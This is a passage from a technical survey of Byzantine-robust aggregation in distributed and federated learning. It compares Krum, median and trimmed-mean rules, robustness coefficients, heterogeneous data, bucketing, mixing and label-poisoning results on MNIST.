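Iterative filtering, which Su and Xu had substituted for the geometric median, has a first term that depends less favourably on f/n but does not contain d. When a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, this term is smaller than the coordinate-wise median's if d exceeds 10. The 2019 paper therefore recommends the median and the trimmed mean for models with few parameters and filtering for large ones.

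The error itself can grow with d, not just the proven bounds, because attackers can shift every coordinate a little and the shifts add up. A bias of 0.14 standard errors in each of 10,000 coordinates moves the whole vector by 14 standard errors, whereas the first term of the lower bound does not grow with d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, show that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can each have an error of order √(f/n)·√d/√s if the only assumption is that the noise has bounded variance in every direction.

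Zhu and colleagues also object that bounded skewness and sub-exponential gradients are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. Yin and colleagues verified both for a linear regression whose inputs are all −1 or +1, but the upper bound they proved for the absolute skewness is 480, compared with about 1.6 for a normal distribution. The true value may be much lower, but satisfying the condition for the median using the proven bound would take more than 200,000 samples per worker.

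### A version with a single round

Yin and colleagues also propose a method that needs only one round of communication. Each worker finds the parameters that minimise the loss on its own samples and sends them to the server, which takes their coordinate-wise median. Feng and colleagues' method is very similar but takes a geometric median. With the normal approximation, Yin and colleagues obtain the same rate as for the median of gradients, (f/n)/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s, but only for quadratic losses.

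Since the server computes only one median, the proof does not need a grid, and the required number of workers grows with log d instead of d. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, 100,000 samples and 1,000 parameters, the first two terms of the corresponding condition add to 0.42, below the limit of 1/2. In the condition for gradient descent, the second term alone would exceed 11. But as in the method of Feng and colleagues, each worker must have enough data to fit the whole model.

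### The MNIST experiments

To test the rules, Yin and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images randomly and equally among the workers. On the faulty workers, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. These workers then computed their gradients in the normal way and sent vectors of moderate size, which are harder to recognise than the huge vectors sent by faulty workers in the experiments with Krum.

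They trained a logistic regression with 40 workers, two of them faulty, and a convolutional network with ten workers, one of them faulty. For the network, each worker used a tenth of its images in every round. In the test of the one-round method, one of ten workers had random labels. The table shows the accuracy on test images, in per cent:

| Experiment | Mean, no faults | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
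|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5% faulty | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, 10% faulty | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression in one round, 10% faulty | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

Mislabelled data on two of the 40 workers lowered the plain mean's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, and both robust rules recovered at least 90% of that loss. The difference of 0.3 points between them is too small to show which is better. The gradient-descent runs probably ended before the model was fully trained, since the one-round method reached 91.8% with the same type of model and no faults.

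On the convolutional network, the median stayed 6.9 points below the result without faults, and the trimmed mean 3.6 points. One likely reason is noise, since each gradient came from only 600 images. With ten workers, the median uses only the two middle values in each coordinate, while the trimmed mean averages eight.

The faulty workers in these tests had no information about the aggregation rule and were not designed to exploit it. Zhu and colleagues later ran more hostile tests on image classification, with 20 malicious participants out of 100. The trimmed mean failed against two of their attacks. The median also failed against one of these but withstood the other, which different researchers had designed specifically against the trimmed mean.

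The experiments also made the task easier for the rules by building in two of the assumptions on which the theory depends. Yin and colleagues split the images at random, so all honest workers had data from the same distribution, with a similar mix of digits. They set β to the true share of faulty workers (0.05 in one experiment and 0.1 in the other), which a server in a real system would not know.

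## One definition of robustness for all the rules

By 2018, every rule had a convergence theorem, but the theorems rested on such different assumptions that nobody could use them to compare the rules. Krum's theorem assumes a gradient several times longer than the noise in it, the geometric median's assumes a strongly convex loss, and the coordinate-wise median's assumes more honest workers than parameters. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* raised this objection in 2022 and added that real training often violates such assumptions. It proposed testing a rule separately from the training loop, as a way of averaging n vectors when f of them may be bad.

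The test is called resilient averaging. A rule passes with coefficient λ if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them, its output lies within λ times the diameter of S from the mean of S. No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f). Of the six rules that the 2022 paper lists, only one stays within a constant factor of this limit regardless of the dimension. It averages the subset of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter. Blanchard and colleagues had rejected a similar approach because the server would have to examine every subset.

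### The definition

The diameter is a crude measure, since it depends only on the two members of S that are farthest apart. In 2023, *Fixing by Mixing* replaced it with an average. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the members of S),

where x̄ is the mean of S. The right-hand average is the mean squared spread of S. A smaller κ means a more accurate rule.

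The definition applies to any n vectors and involves no probability. The noise can have any size, and the attackers may choose their vectors after seeing everyone else's. The server does not know which n − f workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every S to ensure that it holds for the honest set.

In the seven-gradient example, the honest set has mean (1, 1) and a mean squared spread of 0.04. Krum's output, (1.0, 0.9), has a squared distance of 0.01 from that mean, so the ratio of squared distance to spread is 0.25. The ratio is 0.5 for the coordinate-wise median and about 102 for the plain mean. The attackers can raise the plain mean's ratio without limit by moving their gradients farther away, so no κ works for the plain mean.

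A slight change to the same example shows why κ can never be zero. If all five honest vectors move to (1, 1) and the other two stay at (−4, −4), the five have no spread, so a robust rule must output exactly (1, 1). But the definition also applies to the set containing the two vectors at (−4, −4) and three of the others. Its mean is (−1, −1), at a squared distance of 8 from the output, and its spread is 12. Therefore κ must be at least 8/12, or 2/3. For general n and f, the same argument gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

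### From κ to convergence

Let Q be the average loss of the honest workers on their own data, and let ḡ be its gradient. If every worker uses all its samples, ḡ is the mean of the honest gradients. Suppose that the gradient of Q changes by at most M times the distance between two parameter vectors, and that the server takes steps of size 1/M along its output R. One step then changes the loss by

Q(θₜ) − Q(θₜ₋₁) ≤ (‖R − ḡ‖² − ‖ḡ‖²)/(2M).

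If the mean squared spread of the honest gradients never exceeds G², the definition limits ‖R − ḡ‖² to κG². The loss therefore falls in every round in which ‖ḡ‖ is greater than √κ·G. It cannot fall below its lowest value Q\*, so over T rounds the average of ‖ḡ‖² is at most

κG² + 2M(Q(θ₀) − Q\*)/T.

The second term approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, but the first does not. The server has no access to ḡ, so it cannot identify the round with the smallest gradient. It instead keeps the parameters from the round with the shortest R, which raises the bound to 4κG² + 4M(Q(θ₀) − Q\*)/T.

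The theorem does not require the loss to be convex. Its proof also does not need the grid of parameter values that Chen and colleagues used, because the inequality holds for any vectors, even those influenced by earlier rounds or attackers. However, the theorem covers only the loss on the honest workers' own samples, whereas Chen and colleagues bounded the distance to the best parameters for new data.

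### The rules compared

*Fixing by Mixing* works out κ for four rules, with a small change to Krum:

| Rule | Proven κ | n = 20, f = 4 | n = 20, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (modified) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.00 | 6.33 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 4.46 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 4.46 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 | 0.35 |
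| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.06 |

The new proof greatly improves Krum's theoretical guarantee. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the 2017 proof bounds the squared error at about 91 times the variance of an honest gradient, while the new proof bounds it at 8 times the spread.

The trimmed mean stands out because its κ shrinks along with f. As in the proof by Yin and colleagues, the values it averages in each coordinate differ from the honest ones in at most 3f places. Each Byzantine value that survives trimming can also be matched with a trimmed honest value at least as far from the honest mean. With few Byzantine workers, the result therefore stays close to the honest mean, and with none the rule is the plain mean.

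The other three rules, Krum and the two medians, cannot match this, even with a better proof. Suppose that eight of the 16 honest workers send −1, the other eight send +1, and the four Byzantine workers also send +1. The honest mean is 0 and the spread is 1. Krum and both medians output 1, so their κ is at least 1. The trimmed mean keeps four values of −1 and eight of +1 and outputs 1/3, so its ratio is only 1/9. Even a single Byzantine worker can make Krum and the medians output 1 if the 20 other workers are evenly split between −1 and +1.

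None of the formulas contains the number of parameters d, but the error of coordinate-wise rules can still grow with d. For the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, a κ that is valid for one coordinate is valid for the whole vector, because squared distances add up over the coordinates. The spread G² adds up in the same way. If honest workers each draw s samples from one distribution, and each entry of a single-sample gradient has variance σ², then G² is about dσ²/s. With κ of order f/n, the error √κ·G is of order √(f/n)·√d/√s, the same rate that Zhu and colleagues found for these rules. The trimmed mean therefore has close to the best possible κ but is not the best choice for a large model. Filtering has a smaller error there because its guarantee depends on the largest variance in any single direction rather than the total variance over all d directions.

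### One more neighbour for Krum

The original Krum scores each vector by the sum of its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the vector with the lowest score. With five workers, two of them Byzantine, it counts only one neighbour. If both attackers send the same vector, each is the other's nearest neighbour and both score zero, so Krum outputs their vector, however far it is from the honest ones.

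The modified rule counts n − f − 1 neighbours, which is two in this case. An attacker has only one accomplice, so the score of its vector must include the distance to at least one honest vector. In general, at most f − 1 of a Byzantine vector's neighbours are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f are honest. When n > 2f, this guarantees at least one honest neighbour, so the old requirement of n > 2f + 2 is unnecessary.

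Unlike the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, the newer one allows for this extra neighbour because it compares the winning score with an honest vector's distances to the n − f − 1 other honest vectors.

### Multi-Krum and the smallest possible κ

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for κ = 8 is also (f, κ)-robust for any larger κ. The values in the table come from proofs and may not be the smallest possible, so a rule may look worse than another only because its proof is less careful. In February 2026, Bareilles and colleagues defined κ\* as the smallest constant that works for a given rule, which is the largest ratio of squared error to spread over all vectors and all sets S. They call this "an" optimal notion of robustness, and explain in a footnote that they avoided "the" because someone might want more from a rule than closeness to the honest mean.

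They also object that *Fixing by Mixing* described loose values as tight. The disagreement is partly about what "tight" means, since the 2023 appendix claims only that the values have the right order of magnitude.

For Krum and for Multi-Krum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, Bareilles and colleagues prove limits on κ\* from both sides. With n = 20 and f = 4, the limits are:

| Rule | κ\* is at least | κ\* is at most |
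|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f = 16 | 1.33 | 4.43 |

The upper limit for Multi-Krum stays at Krum's 7.77 until m = 10, where it starts to fall. When Byzantine workers are very rare, the limit starts to fall at about m = 0.17n.

The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from a simple attack in which four honest workers send −1, the other twelve send 0, and the four Byzantine workers send 0.999. The vectors at 0 have the lowest scores, and those at 0.999 score slightly lower than those at −1 because they are slightly nearer to 0. Multi-Krum therefore keeps all four Byzantine vectors and discards the four honest ones at −1. Its output is about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The trimmed mean would output 0, which is half as far from the honest mean.

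Bareilles and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum is robust, as practitioners had assumed for years, but not that it is more robust than Krum. For m = n − f, the upper limit for Multi-Krum is above n/(n − 2f) and the lower limit for Krum is below it, so the two ranges overlap for every n and f. κ\* is still unknown for the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median.

### Byzantine workers as a source of gradient error

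The convergence proof uses only one fact about the attackers, which is that R misses ḡ by a limited amount. Optimisation researchers had long studied gradient descent with gradients that are slightly wrong for other reasons. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, made the connection exact. An inexact gradient, in their sense, has a squared error of at most

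ζ² + α‖ḡ‖²,

with one fixed part and one part proportional to the squared length of the true gradient. Suppose that the spread of the honest gradients has a limit of the same form, G² + B²‖ḡ‖². Multiplying by κ then gives ζ² = κG² and α = κB², and any theorem about inexact gradients applies to Byzantine workers without a new proof.

Gaucher and colleagues start with a 2020 theorem on biased gradients. For a strongly convex loss with constant L, a step size η of at most 1/M and κB² < 1, it gives

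Q(θ_T) − Q\* ≤ (1 − ηL(1 − κB²))ᵀ · (Q(θ₀) − Q\*) + κG²/(L(1 − κB²)).

If κ is of order f/(n − 2f) and κB² is well below 1, the last term matches, up to a constant, the smallest error that any algorithm can guarantee. When workers send exact gradients, a method can achieve this without keeping track of which worker sent what, which Gaucher and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

Under the condition κB² < 1, a rule with a smaller κ allows a larger B². With n = 20 and f = 4, the proven values of κ require B² to be below 1/8 for Krum and below 3/8 for the trimmed mean. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule with a smaller κ, based on Huber's estimator from 1964. The server starts from a guess y, measures the distance from y to every vector, and takes the 2f-th largest distance as a threshold. It shortens every longer difference xᵢ − y to that threshold, adds up all the differences, divides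 by n − f, and moves y by the result. Repeating these steps brings κ close to 2f/(n − 3f), which is 1 when n = 20 and f = 4. But the rule needs n > 3f, and its κ becomes very large as f approaches n/3.

The connection also allows faster methods. Accelerated gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to √(M/L) instead of M/L, but in their analysis it tolerates a proportional error α of only about 1/√(M/L). If M/L is 10,000, α must stay below roughly 0.01, whereas plain gradient descent only needs α below 1. A second method uses a substitute loss that the server can compute by itself, for example from a small dataset. The server does more work in each round, but the method needs fewer rounds.

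They tested the methods on MNIST with logistic regression, 40 honest workers and the Huber rule. The attackers sent the honest mean plus a multiple of the honest standard deviation in each coordinate, and tuned the multiple to do the most damage. With randomly split data and no attackers, plain gradient descent took 2,428 rounds to reduce the excess loss, Q − Q\*, to 0.01% of its starting value. The accelerated method took 367 rounds and the substitute-loss method took 32. With one attacker, all three stalled at about 0.35% of the starting value, after 1,038, 267 and 17 rounds respectively. With ten attackers, plain gradient descent stalled at 29%.

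### Measured comparisons

Experiments, like proofs, needed a common standard. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, complain that most published results come from custom code, with different attacks and measures of success. Their open-source library puts the main rules and attacks in one place. For attacks of adjustable strength, it searches for the setting that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean, which is the distance that κ limits. For each attack, it records the best test accuracy reached during training, and the lowest of these figures is the rule's score. In their example, the trimmed mean did well against one attack and worse against two others, so testing a rule against a single attack can be misleading.

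*Fixing by Mixing* reports the same kind of score for all four rules. It trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, for 800 rounds under five attacks. The workers sent running averages of their gradients, and each honest worker had a very uneven mix of digits. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%. The table sets the results beside the proven κ for n = 17 and f = 4:

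| Rule | Proven κ | Accuracy under the worst attack | Accuracy under the mildest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.67 | 10.2% | 86.8% |
| Geometric median | 8.35 | 57.9% | 96.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.35 | 19.5% | 68.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.85 | 27.5% | 89.8% |

Krum's lowest score is no better than guessing among ten digits. The proven κ does not predict the ranking. The two medians have the same κ, but their scores under their worst attacks differ by 38 points. The trimmed mean has by far the smallest κ but scores well below the geometric median. Three of the four lowest scores had standard deviations of around 10 points across repetitions, which is too little to explain the 38-point gap.

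With a small κ, the error is guaranteed to be small only relative to the spread of the honest gradients. In this test the spread was large even without an attack, because a worker with mostly 3s and a worker with mostly 7s compute very different gradients.

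## The assumption that honest workers draw from the same distribution

The proofs for all three original approaches (Krum, the geometric median of group means and the coordinate-wise rules) assume that honest gradients are i.i.d., which is false when workers hold different digits. In a data centre, an engineer can satisfy this assumption by shuffling the data before dividing it among the machines. This isn't possible with the data on people's phones, which varies with the owner.

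### Where the founding proofs use it

Krum's proof relies on the expected squared distance between two honest gradients, which is 2dσ² if both come from the same distribution. If the expected gradients of two workers differ by a vector v, this squared distance grows by ‖v‖². Larger batches, the usual remedy for noisy gradients, reduce σ but not v. Blanchard and colleagues address the assumption in one sentence, writing that workers can satisfy it by drawing every sample uniformly and independently, "as classically assumed in the literature of machine learning".

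The abstract of the NIPS version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper lists "biases in local datasets" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs and attackers. On this view, a worker that follows the protocol but holds unusual data is faulty. This is consistent with the theorem, in which every worker that does not draw from the common distribution has to count towards f. But f must stay below half of n, and in federated learning most workers' data may be unusual in some way. The model would also learn little from the people whose gradients Krum never selects.

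Chen and colleagues assume that all N samples are i.i.d., which makes the errors of the k groups i.i.d. too. If each group independently has a small chance of having misleading data, it is very unlikely that many groups will have it at once. With 100 groups and a 5% chance for each, the probability that more than 20 are misleading is below one in a million by their bound. But if a third of the groups consist of people who write in another language, those groups may be misleading every time, however many samples they have. Chen and colleagues had federated learning in mind, but they leave unevenly distributed training data to future work.

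Yin and colleagues also cite federated learning as a motive, yet they assume that every worker's samples come from a single distribution, and they split MNIST at random to match. Their proof for the median requires about half of the honest averages to fall on each side of g, which follows from near-symmetry only if all the averages have the same expected value. Their proof for the trimmed mean still works for heterogeneous data, but then r, the largest error of any honest worker, and the bound both stop shrinking as s grows.

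### Damage without an attacker

In a simple example, five honest workers train a model with one parameter, θ. Each worker's loss is (θ − m)²/2, with m = 1 for three of them and m = −4 for the other two. At θ = 0, their gradients are −1, −1, −1, 4 and 4. The mean is 1, so ordinary gradient descent lowers θ until it reaches −1, where the average loss is smallest. The median is −1, so a server that uses it raises θ until it reaches 1, which minimizes the loss for three workers but increases it for the other two. Krum with f = 1 and the geometric median also output −1. The trimmed mean outputs 2/3 if it removes only one value from each end, so it moves θ in the right direction.

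Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this effect on MNIST with 20 workers and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before it and gave different workers different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, although all three had reached at least 97.7% on shuffled data. According to the paper, scores this low correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

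An attacker can make the problem worse without sending any false gradients. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues devised, all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker. If the honest gradients are −1, −1, 4, 4 and 4, their mean is 2 and their median is 4. Two Byzantine workers that copy −1 pull the median down to −1, while the plain mean only falls to 1.14. The server has no grounds for rejecting the copies, since an honest worker computed the same gradient. Even if the server discarded exact duplicates, a little added noise would disguise the copies. With 25 workers, five of them mimics, averaging reached 92.7% accuracy on unevenly distributed data, compared with 78.9% for the geometric median, 64.3% for the coordinate-wise median and 37.3% for Krum.

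### Why the server cannot tell the difference

Suppose the server receives −1, −1, −1, 4 and 4, and the only other information it has is that at most two workers are Byzantine. The right answer is the average of the honest workers' values, which is 1 if all five are honest and −1 if the two that sent 4 are Byzantine. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its output must be off by at least 1 in one of them.

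With i.i.d. data, the server can also mistake an unusual honest gradient for a Byzantine one, but this becomes less likely as each worker collects more samples. Honest gradients move closer together, and a vector that stays far from the rest is almost certainly Byzantine. With heterogeneous data, such a vector may come from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server should ignore this worker if it is malicious and value it highly if it is honest. They prove that the resulting error remains no matter how many gradients the workers compute.

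A server with outside information can distinguish honest workers with unusual data from Byzantine ones. Karimireddy and colleagues cite methods that cope with heterogeneous data when the server has the entire training set, but federated learning is designed to avoid giving the server that data.

### When an exact answer is possible

Su and Vaidya had shown that, in general, no algorithm can find the exact minimum of the honest workers' total cost. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020), Gupta and Vaidya showed that, for convex, differentiable cost functions, 2f-redundancy is necessary and sufficient for finding it. This means that a point minimises the total cost of all honest workers if and only if it minimises the total cost of any n − 2f of them.

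Part of the proof compares two runs of the same algorithm. In the first, all n workers are honest. In the second, worker i is Byzantine but behaves exactly as it did in the first. The server receives the same messages in both runs, so it returns the same answer. That answer must minimise both the total loss of all n workers and the total loss of the other n − 1. Both totals have zero gradient at that point, so their difference, which is worker i's loss, does too. The point therefore also minimises worker i's loss. Since i could be any worker, the losses of all n workers must share a minimum point.

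Workers can meet the condition with quite different data. Suppose four workers, at most one of them Byzantine, are measuring two unknown numbers, x and y. Their respective measurements are x = 1, y = 1, x + y = 2 and x − y = 0, and each worker's loss is its squared error. Each loss is minimized along a line, and any two of the four lines meet only at (1, 1). If the last worker falsely reports that x − y = 5, the other three lines still meet at (1, 1), and no other point lies on more than two lines, so the server can find the right answer.

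This fails when measurements are noisy, because the lines no longer pass through a single point. Liu and colleagues add that workers with identical data distributions satisfy 2f-redundancy if their costs are measured by expected loss, but that such workers are rare in practice. In their approximate version, the minimum for any n − f workers must lie within ε of the minimum for any n − 2f or more of the same workers. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of ε only if this condition holds, and an error of 2ε is achievable whenever it does. For the five workers with m = 1 or m = −4, and f = 1, the smallest ε that satisfies the condition is 1.25. The guaranteed error is then 2.5, half the distance between the two values of m.

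Without any redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya's guarantee is weaker. If the costs are never negative, their algorithm finds a point at which all but f of the honest workers have a combined cost no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest workers. The guarantee does not cover the f honest workers left out.

Redundancy does not make every algorithm work, either. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, proposed a method that needs no server. Each worker discards the f estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then goes to the nearest point that minimises its own cost. Their proof requires f/(n − f) to be less than (1 − √(1 + L/M))², where L and M are the strong-convexity and smoothness constants. Because L cannot exceed M, this bound is at most about 0.17, so the proof covers only systems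 with fewer than 15% Byzantine workers.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the disagreement between honest workers with two numbers, G and B. Let gᵢ be worker i's gradient on all its own data, and ḡ the mean of the honest workers' gradients. At every θ, G and B must satisfy

(average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over the honest workers) ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

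G measures the disagreement that remains at the minimum, where ḡ is zero, and B the disagreement that grows with ḡ. For the five workers above, the average is 6 at every θ, so G² = 6 and B = 0.

Most earlier theory used only G, which does not cover even linear regression. If two honest workers have gradients θ and 0, their mean is θ/2 and their mean squared spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. A bound that uses both G and B fits this spread exactly with G = 0 and B = 1.

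Disagreement of the second kind lowers the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any accuracy unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is the usual one half when B = 0, a quarter when B² = 2, and a tenth when B² = 8.

A simple pattern of gradients explains the formula. Suppose that n − 2f honest workers have a gradient of zero and the other f honest workers have the gradient v. The spread is then (n − 2f)/f times ‖ḡ‖². The definition permits this, even with G = 0, if B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, which is the same as f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). Now suppose the f Byzantine workers send −v. The server receives f copies of v, f copies of −v and n − 2f zeros, and it cannot tell which group of f workers is honest. The full proof constructs cost functions that produce this pattern, with the minimum when one group is honest arbitrarily far from the minimum when the other is.

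Below the breakdown point, the smallest squared gradient that any algorithm can guarantee is

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the floor is G²/12 if B = 0, G²/4 if B² = 2, and 2.5G² if B² = 2.9, just short of the limit of 3. Gradient descent with an aggregation rule of coefficient κ reaches κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² < 1. A rule with the lowest conceivable κ would come within a factor of four of the floor, but Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that attains this κ. In the same theorem, the error from the starting point shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − κB², so attackers may be able to slow training as well as spoil its result.

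B is hard to estimate in a real system. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2M′/L − 1 always suffices, where M′ is the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers. If M′ is ten times L, this gives B² = 19 and a breakdown point of 1/21, though the smallest valid B² may be much lower.

They also looked for the breakdown point in an experiment. Ten honest workers trained a logistic regression on MNIST, each with images of a single digit, while one to nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, each combined with the mixing step described below, all failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2. The experiment cannot show that every other rule would also fail there, but the old limit of one half gave no reason to expect these failures.

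The floor disappears when G = 0, which Karimireddy and colleagues think is common. A model with enough parameters can fit the data of all honest workers at once, so their gradients are all zero at the same point. As training approaches that point, honest gradients become more alike, and an attacker's vectors stand out. Their theorem for this case guarantees convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, but it requires B² < n/(60cf), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, B² must be below 1/6, while the breakdown point would permit anything up to 8. A model that fits all the training data can also be inaccurate on new data.

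### Bucketing

If honest gradients are too far apart for a robust rule, the server can bring them closer together before it applies the rule. Karimireddy and colleagues do this by averaging at random:

1. The server shuffles the n vectors.
2. It divides them into buckets of b vectors each. (The last bucket may be smaller.)
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies Krum, a median or another rule to the averages.

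Bucketing resembles the geometric median of group means, but it draws new groups in every round, whereas Chen and colleagues fix them before training. Each honest worker therefore shares a bucket with different workers over time, and no group of honest workers is outvoted in every round.

With b = 2, the gradients −1, −1, −1, 4 and 4 form two pairs and a single. Of the 15 possible groupings, 12 give a median of 1.5 and three give −1. The average output is 1, which happens to equal the honest mean, but the server still steps in the wrong direction in one round out of five.

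Averaging in buckets of size b reduces the expected squared distance between honest inputs by a factor of b. But one Byzantine vector contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can also grow by a factor of b. If five of 25 workers are Byzantine, buckets of two produce 13 averages, at most five of them bad, while buckets of three produce only nine, so the five attackers could control a majority. For suitable b, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that Krum and the geometric median have an expected squared error of order f/n times the spread, which matches the lower bound for B = 0. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median contains an extra factor of d.

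They repeated their two MNIST experiments with buckets of two. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the unevenly distributed data:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
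| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

Bucketing improved Krum and both medians by 3 to 16 points, though none of them quite matched the plain average. Centred clipping worked almost as well without bucketing. This rule starts from a guess at the mean, shortens any difference from the guess that exceeds a fixed limit, and averages the results, so every worker has some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use, but the right limit depends on the spread of the honest gradients, and the server does not have that information.

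### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* criticizes bucketing because shuffling reduces the spread of the honest vectors only in expectation, and the randomness remains even when workers send exact gradients. It proposes a deterministic alternative, in which the server replaces every vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

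Any two sets of n − f vectors out of n share at least n − 2f vectors, so two such averages can differ in at most f of their n − f terms. The honest averages are therefore close together if f is small. A Byzantine vector can enter an honest worker's average only if it is at least as near as some honest vector it displaces, which limits the harm it can do.

With f = 1, mixing replaces each −1 in the example with the average of −1, −1, −1 and 4, which is 0.25, and each 4 with 1.5. The median becomes 0.25, which is still below the honest mean of 1 but has the right sign in every round. With f = 2, each average covers only three vectors, so the −1s stay unchanged and the median is −1 again. No robust rule could avoid this, because the three workers that agree may be the only honest ones, in which case −1 is correct.

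A lemma in *Fixing by Mixing* says that mixing turns a rule's coefficient κ into at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1).

If κ does not grow with n, the new coefficient is of order f/n, the best possible. But the factor of 8 matters in small systems. With 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, the lemma lowers the proven κ for Krum from 6.33 to 3.09. With four Byzantine, it gives 18, which is worse than the 8 proven without mixing.

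The measured improvement is much clearer. In the MNIST tests already mentioned, with 17 workers and four of them Byzantine, the accuracies under the worst attack were, in per cent:

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

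Bucketing made the geometric median worse, and its results varied by 11 to 21 points between repetitions. The median and the trimmed mean had identical scores with bucketing, probably because grouping in pairs gives nine buckets, and trimming four of the nine averages from each end leaves only the median.

Mixing did not always give the best result. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but only 81.3% with mixing, and under three others it did better with bucketing than with mixing. Mixing also takes on the order of n²d operations, the same order as Krum. Its best score is 19 points below what averaging achieved without attackers.

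### When the plain mean is the better choice

All these repairs assume an attacker that can send any vector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider a weaker attacker that can only corrupt the labels on some workers' data, while the workers still follow the protocol. For example, users of an organisation's email system might mark spam as legitimate to sabotage its filter, but be unable to alter the software that computes the gradients.

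Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest mean ḡ, and let ξ be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and ḡ. With f poisoned workers, the plain mean of all n gradients is

ḡ + (1/n) · (sum of the poisoned workers' differences from ḡ),

so its error is at most (f/n)·A. A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ, where ρ is a coefficient similar to √κ. Peng and colleagues show that ρ cannot be below f/(n − 2f), or below 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. If A equals ξ and one of ten workers is poisoned, the mean's error is at most 0.1ξ, while no robust rule can guarantee less than 0.125ξ. With four poisoned workers, the figures are 0.4ξ and ξ.

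The comparison therefore depends on the size of A relative to ξ. When honest workers have similar data, ξ is small, mislabelled data stand out, and robust rules have the advantage. But when honest workers differ greatly, a mislabelled dataset is no more unusual than an honest one, and a rule that discards outliers removes more honest information than false. Peng and colleagues prove that A has a fixed upper limit for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier. They also show that A is at most of the same order as ξ if every honest worker holds a different class and all workers' inputs are of similar size. In that case, the mean's error is of the same order as the best that any algorithm can guarantee.

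Their experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. It changed each label y to 9 − y, or to the label with the lowest probability under the current model. With softmax regression on shuffled MNIST data, the mean was clearly less accurate than every robust rule, in line with Yin and colleagues' results for the 9 − y attack. When each worker held a single digit, accuracy fell under all the rules, but the mean did best. The mean also did best with neural networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, when each worker held one class, while the trimmed mean failed. No rule could have matched training without the attack in this setting, because the poisoned worker held the only images of its class.

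The mean is still unsafe in general, because a single worker that can change the vector it sends, rather than only its labels, can control the result. The finding is useful when the organisation running the training can protect the workers' software but cannot vouch for their data.

### Sharing only part of the model

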